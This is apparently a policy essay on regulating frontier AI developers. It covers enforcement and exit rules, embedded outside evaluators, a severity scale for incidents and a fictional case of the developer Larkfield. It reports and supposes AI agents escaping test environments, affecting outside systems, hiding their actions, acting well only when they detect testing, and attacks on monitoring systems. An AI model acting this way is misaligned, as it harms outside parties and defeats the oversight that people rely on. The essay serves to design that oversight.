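*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, contains the most complete set of rules. It studies seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches three for AI. One has mandatory federal standards, one makes federal agencies buy only from authorised developers, and one relies on a certification scheme run by the industry. All three cover only security, meaning protection against the theft, misuse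 or compromise of AI systems.

Under the mandatory version, a developer that fails an audit gets a corrective action plan with deadlines, such as 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. The developer reviews its progress with officials every month. If it doesn't carry out the plan, the regulator can impose rising fines and, for repeated or severe violations, halt training or deployment. A developer that completes the plan returns to "good standing".

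This lets the regulator step oversight up or down, and an unfinished fix is enough to step it up. The exit rule is weaker. Completing a plan shows that the developer did what it promised, but not that the problem is fixed. Arkansas Nuclear One had also completed its smoke tests. Officials can also adjust the deadlines at the monthly reviews, which would hide how late a fix is unless they record the original dates.

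*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, makes the exit depend on results. Developers would pause some of their work when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only if they reached certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, ranging from the weakest, enforced only by public pressure, to the strictest, enforced by law. Results are better evidence than completed actions, but the scheme depends on well-chosen thresholds.

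### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

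Anthropic has gone further towards this. By mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

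OpenAI's November agreements are shorter and narrower. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the check that matters most for unfinished fixes. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

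OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

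An embedded evaluator can report that a fix is overdue but can't order the developer to finish it. A law could add that power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in November, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower overall pace of development.

| Proposal | When oversight increases | How it ends |
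|---|---|---|
| Supervision with discretion | When officials think it should | Left open |
| Dedicated continuous supervision | When officials think it should, with better information | Left open |
| Rules based on the company | Left open | Left open |
| Mandatory security standards | After a failed audit, then after an unfinished plan or repeated violations | The developer completes the plan |
| Coordinated pausing | When a model fails a set of tests | The developer reaches safety thresholds |
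| Embedded evaluators | Left open | Left open |

### Translating the warning signs

To fill these gaps, an authority could start with the signs that nuclear regulators watch. The nearest equivalent of the NRC's allegation count would be the number of reports from a developer's staff. The authority should compare that number with the company's numbers from earlier years, adjusting for headcount because AI developers grow quickly. California and the EU have reporting channels, but outsiders have no figures for individual companies.

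The regulator should also look into a sudden drop in staff reports. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a fall in staff reports after the dismissals would not be good evidence that OpenAI had become safer.

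To track overdue fixes, the authority needs to know the original deadline for each one, how serious the problem is and who confirmed the repair. Some fixes will follow tests rather than incidents. In March 2026, METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An authority would want to know when Anthropic promised to repair each one and whether anyone outside the company had tried the same attacks again. Developers' incident reports to the EU and California are confidential, so the public can't use them to list unfinished fixes.

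Repeat incidents are hard to count because the count depends on how broadly a problem is described. OpenAI's escapes in July and September were the same problem in broad terms, but their exact flaws may have differed. A workable test is whether the fix promised after the earlier incident, applied everywhere it was relevant, would have prevented the later one. This test requires a description of each cause and each promised fix, which developers don't report in any common public format.

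There is some evidence, mostly from Anthropic, on how developers' self-assessments compare with outside reviews. METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to check the company's pilot report on its own risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that a later report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used the company's models. An authority could count the claims in such a report that the reviewer agrees with, disagrees with or can't judge. A developer that allows no reviews will have no recorded disagreements, so the authority has to treat a missing review as missing evidence.

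Missed commitments would seem the easiest sign to use, because developers publish their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and nobody can miss a commitment like that. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear reason. (The scores measure what companies wrote, and practice may be better or worse.)

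Counting missed commitments would favour the developer with the vaguest commitments. It would be fairer to require every developer to make a few measurable commitments, and to count any it drops without explanation as missed. This is achievable, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

### Rating how serious an AI finding is

Authorities most lack an agreed way to rate how serious a problem is. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a failed pump raises the chance of damage to the reactor core, and the NRC can convert that estimate into a colour rating. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI agent that escapes a test environment. Developers also haven't settled how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining this limit.

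Actual harm is a poor basis for the rating. Amodei argues that the Hugging Face attack did very little damage, but that a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe. He may be right, but a rating based on what might have happened gives officials a great deal of room to be arbitrary. A compromise is to rate what investigators can observe, as in this illustrative scale:

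| Rating | What happened | Standard response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One control failed and another stopped the agent | The developer fixes it, and the authority checks a sample of such fixes |
| 2 | An agent got out of its environment, but staff or an alarm stopped it within an hour and it affected nobody outside | The developer analyses the cause and sets deadlines for fixes, and an outsider reviews the analysis |
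| 3 | An agent affected outside systems or ran unnoticed for more than an hour | As for 2, and the authority meets senior managers and tests the fixes itself |
| 4 | An agent caused serious harm, or the developer could not stop it | The developer halts the activity until the authority agrees to a restart |

The authority could raise the rating by one if the agent hid what it was doing. It could also assume, as the NRC does, that an uncorrected cause will keep producing similar events, and ask how the incident would rate if the same weakness remained in the developer's next model. Before using the scale, the authority should have two teams rate the same past incidents separately. If they often disagree, it should rewrite the categories.

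### A fictional case: Larkfield

Larkfield is an invented developer, and the authority in this example has powers that no American regulator has over AI today. In March one of Larkfield's agents gets onto the internet from a closed training environment because an engineer changed a network setting by mistake. It copies files from a university's server, and staff stop it after 40 minutes. Nobody is hurt. The authority rates the incident 3 because the agent affected an outside system.

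Larkfield promises three fixes by 30 June:

- an alarm that stops any run in which an agent contacts an outside address;
- new passwords and access keys for every system the agent could have reached; and
- a check by another engineer on every change to network settings, in both training and testing environments.

Larkfield installs the alarm and replaces the keys on time, but by the deadline its engineers are checking settings only in the training environments. On 20 August an agent in a testing environment gets online through a setting nobody has checked. The alarm stops it within four minutes, before it affects anyone outside.

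This incident rates a 2 on the scale. The standard response is a new analysis, new deadlines and an outside review, which is less than Larkfield got in March. If the response depended only on the scale, oversight would fall for a developer that has broken a promise and had a repeat incident.

The authority has good reasons to do more. The settings check was seven weeks late and would have prevented the August incident. In July Larkfield had rated its containment as strong, although an outside reviewer had already warned that the testing environments lacked the check. Two employees had also told the authority that managers had moved the engineers responsible for the check to a product launch. The late check and the repeat incident are partly the same evidence, so the authority shouldn't count them as independent signs. The warning and the staff reports add more, because they suggest that managers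 knew about the gap and chose not to fix it.

In Larkfield's favour, the alarm worked. This is a reason not to shut down all its training.

The case team writes a memo with the standard response, the reasons for exceeding it, the added measures and the exit criteria. Larkfield has five working days to reply, and then an official outside the team decides. The authority publishes the memo without the security details. (It would also have to record its reasons if it decided against extra measures, which the NRC doesn't require.) The memo adds three measures to the standard response:

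- Two resident evaluators work at Larkfield, with access to its settings, incident records and staff. The authority chooses them and pays them from a levy on all developers.
- Larkfield may not run agents in any closed environment where nobody checks the settings.
- It may not start a training run larger than its largest so far, or release a new model that can act online by itself.

Existing products and safety research continue. The ban on unchecked environments removes the immediate hazard, while the limits on training and release give managers a reason to fix the problem quickly. Before imposing the training limit, the authority confirms that Larkfield plans a larger run in the autumn, so that the limit has an effect from the start, unlike Boeing's production cap.

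| Exit criterion | Threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | In a random sample of 60 changes from the last eight weeks, another engineer checked every one | Resident evaluators |
| Containment | An outside team spends three weeks trying to break out with Larkfield's most capable agents. Larkfield closes every route it finds, and the team fails when it tries them again | The outside team |
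| Behaviour | No attempt at unauthorised access in 30,000 test runs that resemble real use | Evaluators who write their own tests |
| Overdue work | No fix for an incident rated 2 or higher is past its original deadline | The authority |

If one change in 20 were escaping the check, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be less than 5 percent. Once Larkfield has met all four criteria, the authority has 15 working days to lift the limits or publish its reasons for keeping them. The resident evaluators stay three months longer. If another incident with the same cause occurs within a year, the limits return immediately, without the authority having to make its case again. If the limits have not been lifted after six months, an official has to decide in writing whether to continue them, and say which criterion Larkfield has missed.

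### What 30,000 clean runs would show

The figure of 30,000 comes from the same reasoning as a clean period at a nuclear plant, with runs in place of years. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is

P(0) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 29,960. So after 30,000 runs without a failure, the authority can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A rate just below that may still be too high, because a developer that runs its agents 200,000 times a day could have nearly 20 failures a day. Larkfield therefore also has to show that its containment works.

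A good model can fail the test by bad luck. A model whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the standard, has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs. If the test instead allows one failure in 47,500 runs, that model passes 92 percent of the time, while a model that fails 1 run in 10,000 still passes only about 5 percent of the time. The authority has to choose the rule before testing starts. If it begins with 30,000 runs and lets a developer with one failure add another 17,500, the model that fails 1 run in 10,000 will pass about 7.6 percent of the time.

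All of this holds only if the test runs resemble real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the settings tested. Running 300 tasks 100 times each produces 30,000 runs, but it shows much less about a new task than running 30,000 different tasks would. Agents that work together may also fail together. OpenAI's agents acted as a group in July, so a test in which 1,000 agents share one environment may be closer to one independent trial than to 1,000.

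### Objections and replies

Developers change models before any sensible observation period would end. The rate of OpenAI's escapes suggests that a regulator should wait seven months for a clean record, but by then the developer might have replaced the model. Running tests in parallel partly solves this. If each run takes an hour and 1,000 run at once, 30,000 take 30 hours, so a developer can repeat them for every major model. Criteria about the company, such as whether engineers check settings and finish fixes on time, also carry over from one model to the next. Containment results carry over less well, because a barrier that held one model may not hold a more capable one. The outside team would have to test the barrier again each time the developer put a much stronger model behind it.

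There are also too few companies for a reliable baseline. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. The NRC compares each site's allegations with the median, but with five developers the median is just one company's figure. An authority would have to rely on fixed standards and each company's history instead. It could also give every developer the same test in the same month, as bank supervisors do when they examine one issue at several banks. Having few companies makes close oversight more feasible. The Federal Reserve's approach, at 20 staff per company, would take 200 people for ten developers.

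A model may also behave well only because it can tell it is being tested, and this worry is harder to answer. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves in those. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 runs are evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking, and they show only that its failure rate in that situation is below about 1 in 1,000. Evaluators can look at records of real use inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, and OpenAI has agreed to give METR some of its training and monitoring records. Evaluators can also test the barriers separately by telling agents to break out. A network block that stops these agents should also stop one that is only pretending to behave, provided they really were trying their hardest.

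Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of whether models scheme against their developers for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers set out to make a model commit blackmail and kept closing off its other options. An authority shouldn't keep a developer under limits because of a result like that unless it can show that something similar could happen in ordinary use.

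American regulators have neither the staff nor the licensing power for most of this. Wills admits that regulators would have to compete with the industry for experts and may not match its pay. Congress would have to grant the licensing power, and at least one developer has asked for something close to it. In an earlier essay, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, citing the FAA as an example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Without a new law, the government could still set conditions on what it buys, as in the federal version of RAND's scheme, but a developer that didn't need federal customers could ignore those conditions. Embedded evaluators could ease the staff shortage, but only if the developer doesn't choose and pay them.

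Developers may respond to stricter oversight by reporting less. Suppose reporting an incident leads to extra oversight that costs a developer $10 million, and the authority discovers one in four hidden incidents. Hiding an incident is then cheaper on average unless getting caught costs more than $40 million. The authority can raise the penalty for concealment, discover more hidden incidents through staff reports and resident evaluators, or reduce the cost of reporting, as the NRC did by exempting White findings that firms identify themselves. An AI authority could give developers credit for reporting an incident and withdraw that credit if they miss the deadline for the fix. These measures don't help with incidents that the developer never notices.

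The last objection is that slowing AI developers helps their rivals abroad. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. This is a serious argument against stopping a whole national industry for a long time. It is much weaker against limits on one company that has missed its own deadline, because its domestic competitors can carry on and the company can end the limits by finishing the work. The argument gets stronger the longer the limits last. An AI developer held back for more than seven years, as Wells Fargo was, would probably fall far behind competitors at home and abroad.
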